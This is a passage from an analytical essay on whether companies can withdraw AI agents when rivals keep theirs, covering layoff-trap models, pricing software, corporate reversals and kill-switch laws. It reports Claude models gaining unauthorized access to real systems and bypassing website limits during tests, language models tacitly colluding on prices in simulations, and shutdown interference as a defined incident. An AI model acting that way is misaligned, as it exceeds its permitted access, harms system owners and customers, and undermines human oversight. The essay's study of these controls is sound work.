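The model becomes an all-or-nothing prisoner's dilemma when $k = 0$, meaning that the last task is as easy to automate as the first. In that case, with five firms and $s$ between 0.07 and 0.35, every firm automates everything, even though all would earn more if none did.

Rivals matter more directly in an extension of the model where AI also produces more per task than a worker does. Customers' total spending does not rise with output, so a firm that automates more than its competitors takes some of that spending from them. When all firms automate equally, their shares do not change, but each has automated more than before. Better AI therefore increases the excess automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they measure these losses in money, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices.

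### Objections to the model

Everything in the baseline depends on laid-off workers spending less, and so far few companies report layoffs caused by AI. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had made no difference to their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. These figures count businesses rather than jobs, so a company the size of Block counts the same as a corner shop. Still, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by only 0.7 percent over three years, far less than 63 percent.

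This could change, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that use AI in more of their functions are more likely to have cut jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the layoffs needed to test their theory have not yet happened, and describe their result as a structural vulnerability. They suggest looking for mass layoffs accompanied by falling profits, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. McKinsey's finding that 37 percent of respondents credit AI with higher profit does not settle whether their theory is right, because each firm in the table would also report a gain from its own automation while losing more from everyone else's.

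The share of income that workers spend within their own industry deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Half is far too high for any real industry; call-center workers, for example, do not spend half their pay with companies that run call centers. If they spent 1 percent, each layoff would remove only 0.007 from the industry's sales. The five firms would then automate 69.9 percent of tasks if they decided separately and 69.3 percent if they decided together, so an agreement among them would make little difference. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but the lost sales would then fall mostly on companies that do not compete with the firm, and companies across much of the economy would have to limit automation for it to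 help.

In Banerjee and Wang's model, other firms' automation can reverse a firm's decision. They object that *The AI Layoff Trap* covers only the case in which lost sales are too small to reverse the decision.

The two papers also differ on how owners affect the outcome. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the excess shrinks if owners spend their profits in the industry. Banerjee and Wang find that local ownership can make a trap more likely, because automated firms send more of each sales dollar to an AI supplier outside the region, and local owners cannot spend that money. Which effect is larger depends on how much companies pay for AI compared with what they save on wages. Neither paper estimates this from data.

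### Pricing software that raises everyone's profits

Companies that automate the same work can also help each other, at their customers' expense. Petrol stations in Germany gained access to pricing software around 2017. In a 2024 study, Assad, Clark and colleagues examined what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only at those with a competitor nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

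A station's software was therefore worth more once its rival had software too, as with strategic complements. But both stations gained when both adopted it, and drivers paid for that gain. If either station had gone back to setting prices by hand, both would probably have lost money.

Language models can reach a similar result without being told to. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had models such as GPT-4 run simulated firms that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. The market price fell as the firms' total production rose. Each model received its own past decisions, total production, the price and its profit, but not the formula connecting them.

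When the models competed with each other, they limited production, and the price sometimes reached twice the level at which no firm could gain by changing only its own decisions. When they competed against programs that always chose the most profitable response to the latest results, prices stayed competitive. In markets with several firms, having only the largest firms use such programs brought the price back down. These results come from GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so current models may behave differently.

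One seller's return to manual pricing can have a large effect on a market where AI agents set prices. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a model in which the product costs nothing to make and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Suppose there are five sellers and customers will pay up to $1. Each seller's AI agent charges $1 until someone charges less, then 20 cents forever. While all five charge $1, they split the customers equally, so each earns an average of 20 cents per customer in the market.

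One owner now switches off their agent and sets prices by hand. The owner soon undercuts the other four sellers, whose agents then drop their price to 20 cents. By charging 19 cents, the owner wins every customer and earns almost as much as before, while the others earn nothing. Each customer saves 81 cents. But if the agents had dropped their price to zero instead, no seller would earn anything. How much a seller loses by withdrawing its agent therefore depends on how its rivals' agents respond.

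The paper proves a limit on how high prices can stay. It represents the person by any strategy that does about as well over time as the best single price would have done. If a seller whose profit was at or below the median switches to such a strategy, the average price is at most

$$\frac{\ln N + 1}{N}$$

of the maximum, where $N$ is the number of sellers. That is about 52 cents with five sellers, 33 cents with ten and 6 cents with a hundred. If several sellers switch, the limit falls quickly as their number grows.

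This assumes that the agents are not designed to respond when a seller goes back to manual pricing. Collina and colleagues also consider agents that can identify that seller and adapt, and with those agents prices can stay high however many sellers there are. Real customers do not all buy from the cheapest seller, so a real defector would disturb the market less than the one in the model.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

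When two agents negotiate over how to divide a fixed gain, the owner of the weaker agent loses what the other owner wins. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over consumer products as buyers and sellers, and some models got significantly better deals for their users than others did.

This gives a company a reason to match the agents its customers and suppliers use, but not those its rivals use. A company can also protect itself without a better agent. For example, a shop that refuses to haggle over its posted prices has nothing for a buyer's agent to exploit. Fixed prices are less practical for large purchases that companies have always negotiated, but a person can still approve the final terms.

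### How this differs from trading

When traders raced each other on London's stock market, a lead of a few microseconds won the whole trade, but a lead that small would make no difference to a company answering customers' emails.

Suppose customer service makes up 4 percent of a retailer's costs, and AI agents would halve that. If the retailer goes back to human staff while its rivals keep their agents, its costs will be about 2 percent higher than theirs. It can raise prices by about 2 percent and lose some customers, or keep its prices and earn less. Either option would hurt a company with a 15 percent profit margin, but the company could afford it. A supermarket with a 2 percent margin could lose its entire profit. It would face pressure much closer to a market maker's, though over months instead of microseconds.

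A market maker who sets prices by hand struggles because rivals' software can act thousands of times before a person reacts once. The problem does not arise just because the best price wins all the business. In Collina and colleagues' model, the cheapest seller takes every customer, yet a person setting prices by hand can still do well because everyone sets one price per round. Other businesses come closer to the market maker's position when customers use software that compares offers continuously, or when the first acceptable reply wins the job.

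Software companies face an unusual kind of pressure because their customers can now build software themselves. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. Even if a software company and all its direct competitors gave up those tools, it would still have to charge less than its customers would spend on building the product.

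Keeping people can also bring in revenue. Banerjee and Wang cite a field experiment in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI than when the AI worked alone. A firm whose clients will pay for that difference can afford higher costs than its automated rivals. A market maker can't charge extra for human involvement, because a trader who sells at $20.00 gets the same $20.00 whether a person or a program posted the bid.

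## Companies that have pulled AI agents back

If competition makes it impossible for a company to withdraw an AI agent while its rivals keep theirs, a company that tries should lose customers or soon switch the agent back on. Several large companies made headlines between 2024 and 2026 for changing their minds about AI, but most of them don't test this prediction, because they brought people back and kept using AI.

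### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In early 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna launched a customer-service agent built on OpenAI's models. In its first month the agent handled 2.3 million chats, about two-thirds of the total, and Klarna said it did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the company would resume hiring people so that customers could always reach a human.

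Klarna's hiring pilot began with two freelancers. A spokesperson said the company was "still AI-first" and would otherwise keep leaving vacancies unfilled. According to CX Dive, the AI agent still handled two-thirds of all enquiries during the pilot, which was partly intended to replace the thousands of workers Klarna used through outside contractors. The new recruits were therefore meant to take over work from other people at least as much as from the agent.

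By November 2025, Klarna's AI customer service agent did the work of 853 people and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM's (2025) report on the company's earnings call. Klarna then began recruiting its own customers to work part-time in customer service. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said satisfaction scores were "through the roof".

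Klarna (2026) reported that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 27 percent higher than a year earlier, while its spending on customer service and operations rose 14 percent, from $51 million to $58 million. That spending covers more than human support, so the cost of the new hires is unknown. Klarna also kept using its agent throughout, so its growth doesn't show that a company can do without one.

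Klarna's accounts give a rough idea of what fully withdrawing its agent would have cost. Its adjusted operating income, a profit measure that leaves out items such as restructuring and share-based pay, was $65 million in 2025. Losing the $60 million that Klarna estimates the agent saved would have wiped out nearly all of that. Klarna expected $280 million to $300 million for 2026, so the same loss would take about a fifth. The savings estimate may cover more than one year, but the figures suggest that Klarna could afford to withdraw the agent much more easily in 2026 than in 2025.

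Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff said calls were rising. In *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union described managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank told Information Age that it had made an error and apologized to the 45 employees. They could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

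*CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact center takes about 50,000 calls a day. If it was about as busy in 2025, the bot had removed less than 1 percent of calls even by the bank's own figure, and an ordinary rise in demand could easily cancel that out.

The bank restored the jobs but then automated more of its customer service. By July 2026 it had a new platform, built with Microsoft, that handled more than two million phone and message conversations a month. The platform answers simple questions, follows fixed steps for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, and hands the conversation to a person when a customer seems vulnerable. The bank said that in 84.6 percent of self-service messaging conversations in May, the enquiry was resolved in that channel. The bank also plans to use the system outside its retail business, according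 to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

### McDonald's and Ford

In 2024, McDonald's ended a three-year trial of an agent that took drive-through orders. Ivanova reports mistakes such as adding bacon to an ice cream and entering an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Wrong orders annoy customers whatever rival restaurants use, so competition gave McDonald's a reason to stop. Going back was probably easy too, since most of its restaurants had never stopped taking orders by hand. The trial involved too few restaurants for company-wide sales to show whether ending it lost McDonald's any business.

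*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford spent years handing vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let experienced engineers go. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after the AI tools fell short of expectations (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" believed that giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Ford kept the tools, and a spokesperson credited the combination of tools and engineers for recent gains in quality.

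The week Poon spoke, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, for the first time in sixteen years. Its chief executive also said that warranty and recall costs were falling. Bringing people back evidently did not ruin Ford's market position. How much the engineers improved the cars is harder to judge, because the surveyed cars had left the factory before the results were published in June, so any engineer who joined shortly before the announcement cannot have affected them.

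### Anthropic's restrictions on its own agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted some uses of its agents because it was worried about what they might do. On July 30, 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards so the tests could measure their capabilities, and a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet.

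Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by earning rewards for completing tasks. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training, and had added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

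In October Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. The company then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026) says that some of the websites belonged to the US government and that Anthropic also planned closer monitoring and more frequent reports.

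The October suspension was narrow: Anthropic stopped testing its models on the live internet, but the suspension did not apply to customers. A rival that continued such testing would therefore not have directly won business from Anthropic. The suspension may still hurt Anthropic in other ways, because some faults in a model that is never tested on real websites may appear only after release.

An earlier decision probably cost the company more. In April 2026, Anthropic was worried that its use of agents was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The company also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. New features might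 have won customers, so Anthropic did risk some business, but it took nothing away from existing Claude customers.

OpenAI was also holding back some training and releases by September. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Profitable agents that a company considers too risky

A company can drop an agent that performs badly without any help from its competitors. Withdrawal is harder when the agent makes money but managers think it is too dangerous to run, because rivals with fewer worries can go on profiting from theirs. The five companies compare as follows:

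| | What went wrong | What the agent was worth | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's | Wrong orders | Too little to continue after three years | Dropped it |
| Ford | Quality below expectations | Useful alongside engineers | Kept it and added people |
| Commonwealth Bank | Calls rose, according to staff | Less than the bank had assumed | Restored jobs, then automated more |
| Klarna | Lower quality of service | About $60 million in savings | Kept it and gave it more work |
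| Anthropic | Unauthorized actions | More realistic tests, but no direct sales | Cut off its internet access in internal tests |

None of the five companies permanently withdrew a profitable agent because of its risks while competitors kept theirs. Anthropic comes closest, but the agents it restricted in October were not serving customers. The brokers that suspended index arbitrage in 1988 are a better precedent for giving up a profitable activity, though they acted mainly because their customers were angry.

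These cases fit the view that automation persists because it works. McDonald's dropped a system that made obvious mistakes, while Klarna gave more work to one that saved it money. But we would also expect companies trapped by competition to keep their profitable agents, so these cases cannot rule out such a trap.

Stronger evidence would come from a company that wanted to stop and said its rivals prevented it. Anthropic has said something related: it slowed its own work, but says slowing the whole field "requires coordination between government and industry". It also wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to slow down together as soon as possible. This shows which steps Anthropic was willing to take alone, but not how much business it would have lost by going further.

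### What it costs to bring people back

A company that backtracks quickly may have little to rebuild. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision about a month after announcing it, and could let the 45 employees keep their jobs. Ford had to find 350 people who still knew how to do the work. The accounting firm described earlier had relied on its software for seven years before dropping it, and its staff needed about two years to recover their skills.

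Skills can also disappear without layoffs. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, mostly because about 20 percent of employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about half of today's staff will remain in three years. A company could keep a promise not to lay anyone off and still have few employees who remember how the work was done before the agent.

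Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that companies often fail to work out where people add value before they automate. Procedures for work such as bookkeeping are often poorly documented, so a new recruit taking the work back from an agent would have to learn them from colleagues who may have left.

Layoffs can also drive away employees the company meant to keep. Syndio, which makes software for decisions about pay, cut staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Its chief executive assumed that the remaining employees would stay because the job market was weak, but over the next few months the company lost some of the people it most wanted to keep. In August it rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labor economist who had worked there for five years before the layoffs, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business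 site.

The evidence on pay for rehired workers is mixed. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that many people do not want to return to an employer that laid them off, and those who might are asking for more money. But Huxiu mentions an employee who came back six weeks after an AI layoff for 40 percent less. Employers probably have to pay more for rare skills, as Ford may have done, than for work that many people can do.

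A company may also depend on the supplier of its agent. Commonwealth Bank's new platform replaced a patchwork of older systems, so the bank has no complete system to go back to. It moved nearly 700 chatbot topics into Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. Its staff also use the platform for conversation summaries and suggested answers. Even if the bank wanted people to handle every enquiry, it would still need Microsoft's software or a replacement to run the contact center.

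The bank could send more customers to human specialists without rebuilding every channel, because one central agent routes each enquiry and can already send enquiries to them. It would still have to hire enough specialists. Nobody has tested how much leaving Microsoft would cost, and the accounting firm still needed its old supplier's help after dropping the software.

### Reversals that nobody announces

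Surveys indicate that reversals are much more common than the few famous cases suggest. Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources staff involved in layoffs. According to Huxiu's report on the survey, about two-thirds of companies that had cut jobs because of AI had since restored at least a quarter of those jobs. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 percent of companies had restored the same or similar jobs. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, citing several studies, reports that roughly a third of companies either rehired people or regretted replacing them.

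Careerminds and Robert Half both make money when people change jobs, so they have an interest in the subject. More importantly, these surveys count jobs rather than agents in use. A company that rehires half its call-center staff to check an agent's work counts as a reversal, even if the agent handles as many calls as before. This can be misleading. IBM, for example, rehired staff after automating much of its human-resources work, according to Information Age, but its human-resources agent now answers 94 percent of queries, according to Illingworth.

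Companies also have reason to keep quiet about reversals. Beaumont pointed out that shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, which would make a reversal embarrassing to announce. The research firm Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, partly by hiring abroad or at lower pay.

Companies probably drop many agents before anyone outside hears of them. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return, and only 16 percent had spread across the whole company. Some of the rest must have ended without an announcement, which would be further evidence that companies can drop agents that do not work.

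A company that considered withdrawing a profitable agent but kept it is even harder to identify. It restores no jobs, has nothing to announce, and looks the same in an adoption survey as a company that is happy with its agent. Researchers would need board papers, or interviews with managers who were free to speak, to learn whether the company kept the agent because it feared competitors.

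## What would let companies pause or withdraw AI agents together

A company that keeps an AI agent only because it fears its competitors would need a way for all of them to stop at once. Stock exchanges could arrange that. When they halted trading in March 2020, no firm lost orders to a rival that carried on. AI agents lack most of what made this possible:

| | Stock trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
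| **Common venue** | A small number of exchanges, linked by common rules | Websites, phone lines, payment systems and companies' internal software |
| **Power to bind members** | An exchange can reject a firm's orders or expel it | A supplier can cut off a customer, who can go to another supplier |
| **Measurable trigger** | For example, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 | No agreed measure, and harm may take months to appear |
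| **Logs** | Time-stamped records of every order | Separate records at each company and supplier |
| **Regulator** | The SEC approves the rules of every exchange | Authority divided by industry and country |

Records of AI agents are patchy even in finance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, found no study that records coordination across firms in a live market.

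### Who could stand in for an exchange

Model suppliers come closest to being able to pause many companies' agents at once. A company that uses a model over the internet sends every request to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can stop answering. Anthropic did this in June 2026, three days after releasing a model called Fable 5. The US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because screening out every foreign user was impractical. The government let Anthropic restore access from July 1, Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

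Every customer lost the two models at the same moment, so none could use them to get ahead of another. But Anthropic's older models and those of other suppliers remained available, and a company could keep its agents running on one of these. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, advised companies to test fallback models in advance and to consider suppliers in other regions. Companies that follow this advice will find it easier to keep their agents running through the next shutdown of a single supplier. The episode is also a poor test of whether companies can manage without agents, because few can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

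Suppose ten retailers use AI agents for customer service, six through one supplier and four through another. If the first supplier shuts down its service, its six customers stay level with each other but fall behind the other four. Stopping all ten from using agents would require authority over both suppliers and over any model the retailers could download and run themselves.

Cloud companies rent out the computers that many agents run on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have well over half of that market, so orders to those three would reach a lot of agents. But a cloud company generally can't tell whether a customer's program is answering complaints or forecasting the weather, and switching off the computers would stop both.

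Payment networks are better placed to pause agents that buy things. Visa and Mastercard bind banks and merchants by contract, and they penalize merchants whose share of disputed payments passes a set level, much like an exchange's trigger. Both have introduced ways for merchants to recognize approved shopping agents. In principle, they could suspend purchases by agents without stopping purchases by people. They have no such control over agents that answer customers or write software.

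App platforms can also set terms for many companies at once. In January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business service, though companies could still use AI to answer their own customers. Meta kept its own assistant on WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the ban in Italy during an investigation. Exchanges also had a conflict of interest, since they sold faster access to the firms they might have slowed down, but they needed the SEC's approval to change their rules.

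### Halting a whole market

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of an emergency halt for AI trading. In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a market meltdown. She presented this as a question to explore in simulations and did not propose a rule. She worried that agents might respond to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse.

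Exchanges would carry out such a halt, probably when prices moved by a set amount, and a firm could avoid it only by trading somewhere the halt did not reach. Ordinary circuit breakers already work this way, whether people or programs caused the fall. The difficulty with AI comes when trading resumes. Suppose a third of trading firms use the same model, and it treats a false news report as evidence that a bank is failing. A fifteen-minute halt stops the selling, but the model may respond to the report the same way afterwards. Somebody has to correct the model or move the firms to another one during the halt, and an exchange has no authority over the model's supplier.

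Britain's Critical Third Parties regime, a law that lets regulators oversee important suppliers to the financial system, could help. The government had not yet used it in April 2026, but a minister expected the first decisions on which suppliers to include before the end of the year (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents would all sell together. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread until it produced bubbles, and another in which agents given similar instructions made similar trades. But in Federal Reserve experiments, agents built on language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information.

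The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) on June 4 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will build a simulated market and compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others built on language models, to find out what makes the models' decisions converge or diverge. The BIS's outline also lists tests of whether stress amplifies their behavior and whether outside interventions can change it. The intervention tests are the more useful of the two for designing a halt. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has given no results.

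Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so there may be little AI trading to halt for now. Outside trading, it is hard to think of an equivalent to closing the market. Nobody can suspend customer service at every bank for fifteen minutes, and someone whose card has just been stolen should not have to wait.

### Laws that require an off switch

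Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires a company that uses such a system to suspend it if the company has reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay loans, but not those that handle ordinary customer service. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

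The Act also gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which AI agents are built on. Under Article 93, it can ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine a supplier that refuses. This could lastingly remove the model from all its users in the EU, but they could switch to a different one, as Fable's users could.

Several American lawmakers want a similar switch. In October 2026, Klaassen and Frazier objected in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The main House bill specifies these points in some detail.

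The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users or shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down.

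A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is nearly fifteen times its average daily revenue from the technology. But a supplier with sales of $50 billion a year could lose more by obeying, since shutting down a model that brought in a fifth of its sales would cost it about $27 million a day in revenue. The government could also take the supplier to court, and a judge's order would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

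The bill is meant to stop a dangerous model, and each order would go to one company. The secretary would also have to consider measures such as moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Those measures would protect customers but also keep their agents running. The bill would do little for a company that wanted to go back to using people, much as the Market Access Rule does little for a market maker that wants to quote by hand.

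In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let AI companies decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent in September, but Rand Paul blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Supporters hope the new Congress will be more receptive. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) quotes the head of one campaign group urging Democrats to pass the House bill.

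### Registering agents

A halt that applies only to AI agents requires a way to recognize them. European trading rules already require a firm to know which program sent each order. Similarly, a government could require each company to register the tasks it has handed over to AI agents, or a payment network could refuse agents that do not identify themselves.

A register of AI agents would help with both a pause and a withdrawal, though it would not stop any agents on its own. In an emergency, officials could use it to find everyone using a faulty model. If companies agreed to give up agents, each could use it to check that the others had done so.

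The EU AI Act will create a database of high-risk systems, but mainly suppliers and public bodies have to register in it. The database would therefore show that a recruitment agent was on the market, but not which private companies used it.

If the rule covers only agents that act without approval, a company could avoid registering by keeping a person nominally in charge. A clerk who approves 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and will probably come to approve almost all of them unread, as the accountants described earlier did with their tax reports. Breeden doubts that keeping a human in the loop for every action is realistic. A register would work better if it recorded both whether a person had approved the agent's decisions and how many that person had changed.

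### Pledges that take effect when enough rivals join

A company that is afraid to withdraw its AI agents alone could promise to withdraw them once enough competitors have made the same promise. Until then, it could keep using them. Parents in the United States use this design to delay giving their children smartphones. Their pledge, Wait Until 8th, takes effect when ten families in a child's school year have signed.

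Competing companies have more reason to stay out. Suppose ten firms all use agents. Each firm that withdraws its agent loses 2 a year but raises the profit of every other firm by 0.4. The table shows how much better or worse off firms are than if all ten kept their agents:

| Firms that withdraw | Each firm that withdraws | Each firm that keeps its agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | +2.4 |
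| 7 | +0.4 | +2.8 |
| 10 | +1.6 | — |

A pledge that takes effect once seven firms sign protects the signers from a loss. Yet each firm would rather be one of the three that don't sign, because those three gain seven times as much as the signers. If the pledge needs all ten firms, nobody can profit by staying out, but a single firm can block it. Whatever the threshold, a firm that breaks the pledge gains 2 a year, so the penalty has to be larger than that.

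This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If the firms' choices were instead strategic complements, meaning that each firm had more reason to withdraw as others did, the pledge would be easier to keep, and its threshold would only need to be high enough to pass the tipping point.

A signatory could also comply with the pledge's wording while paying a contractor whose agents did the same work. The pledge would therefore have to cover contracted services, and someone would have to audit them. Before making the agreement, the companies would need to know whether they were allowed to.

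### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

A company can lawfully give up AI agents on its own, but agreeing with competitors to do so may be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. The legal concern is reasonable because if all retailers return to human staff and their costs rise by 2 percent, each can raise its prices without losing customers to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, firms withdraw together because they all earn more that way, and a competition authority would want to know whether the higher profits came from customers paying more.

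American courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. A pact against AI agents would restrict a tool rather than bidding, but companies still could not count on winning by saying the agents were unsafe.

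In 1999 the European Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the savings on electricity outweighed the higher prices. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Both agreements limited what rivals would sell, but only the first gave customers a better product. A pact to withdraw agents would have a much better chance of being allowed if the companies could show that customers were getting a safer service.

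Exchanges avoided this problem because they had a regulator. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange could be liable for ordering its members to cut their private phone and wire links to a Texas broker, partly because the SEC could not review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had power over them. The SEC had approved Rule 80A, so brokers could obey it together without fear of a lawsuit.

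Companies using AI agents could seek similar legal protection. The US Department of Justice will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but that does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives companies that join them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used the act during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It would be much harder to apply the act to an agreement among retailers about customer service.

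### RealPage

Competition law can also restrict an automated tool for many companies at once. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the Department of Justice and several states sued it for combining private data from competing landlords in a way that they said helped keep rents high. In a settlement filed with a federal court in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to set rents, though it could still train its models on data at least a year old. It also agreed to redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

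The settlement changed the product for all its users, so no landlord had to give up the old version while a competitor kept it. Landlords could still switch suppliers. To limit that, the government also pursued large landlords directly, and Greystar, the country's biggest apartment manager, had already accepted its own restrictions.

The settlement is closer to a joint withdrawal than anything in the kill-switch bills, but landlords gave up only a few features and kept the software. The case also depended on rivals sharing private data. The settlement would probably not cover software that learned to keep prices high from public prices alone, as some German petrol stations' software may have done. It also came fifteen months after the lawsuit, which is far too slow for an emergency.

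### What AI developers have agreed

At a summit with governments in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so one could stop while another with an equally risky model carried on.

Anthropic made a promise of this kind on its own in 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop even if others did not, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. The promise was about developing models, so we can't infer from it whether a bank or retailer could give up its agents, but Anthropic did say that rivals affected its willingness to stop.

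The most recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. Developers committed to having shutdown mechanisms for the models they operate, including those still in training or used only by their own staff, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They did not set a deadline, agree on a level of risk at which to use the mechanisms, or promise to stop if the others did.

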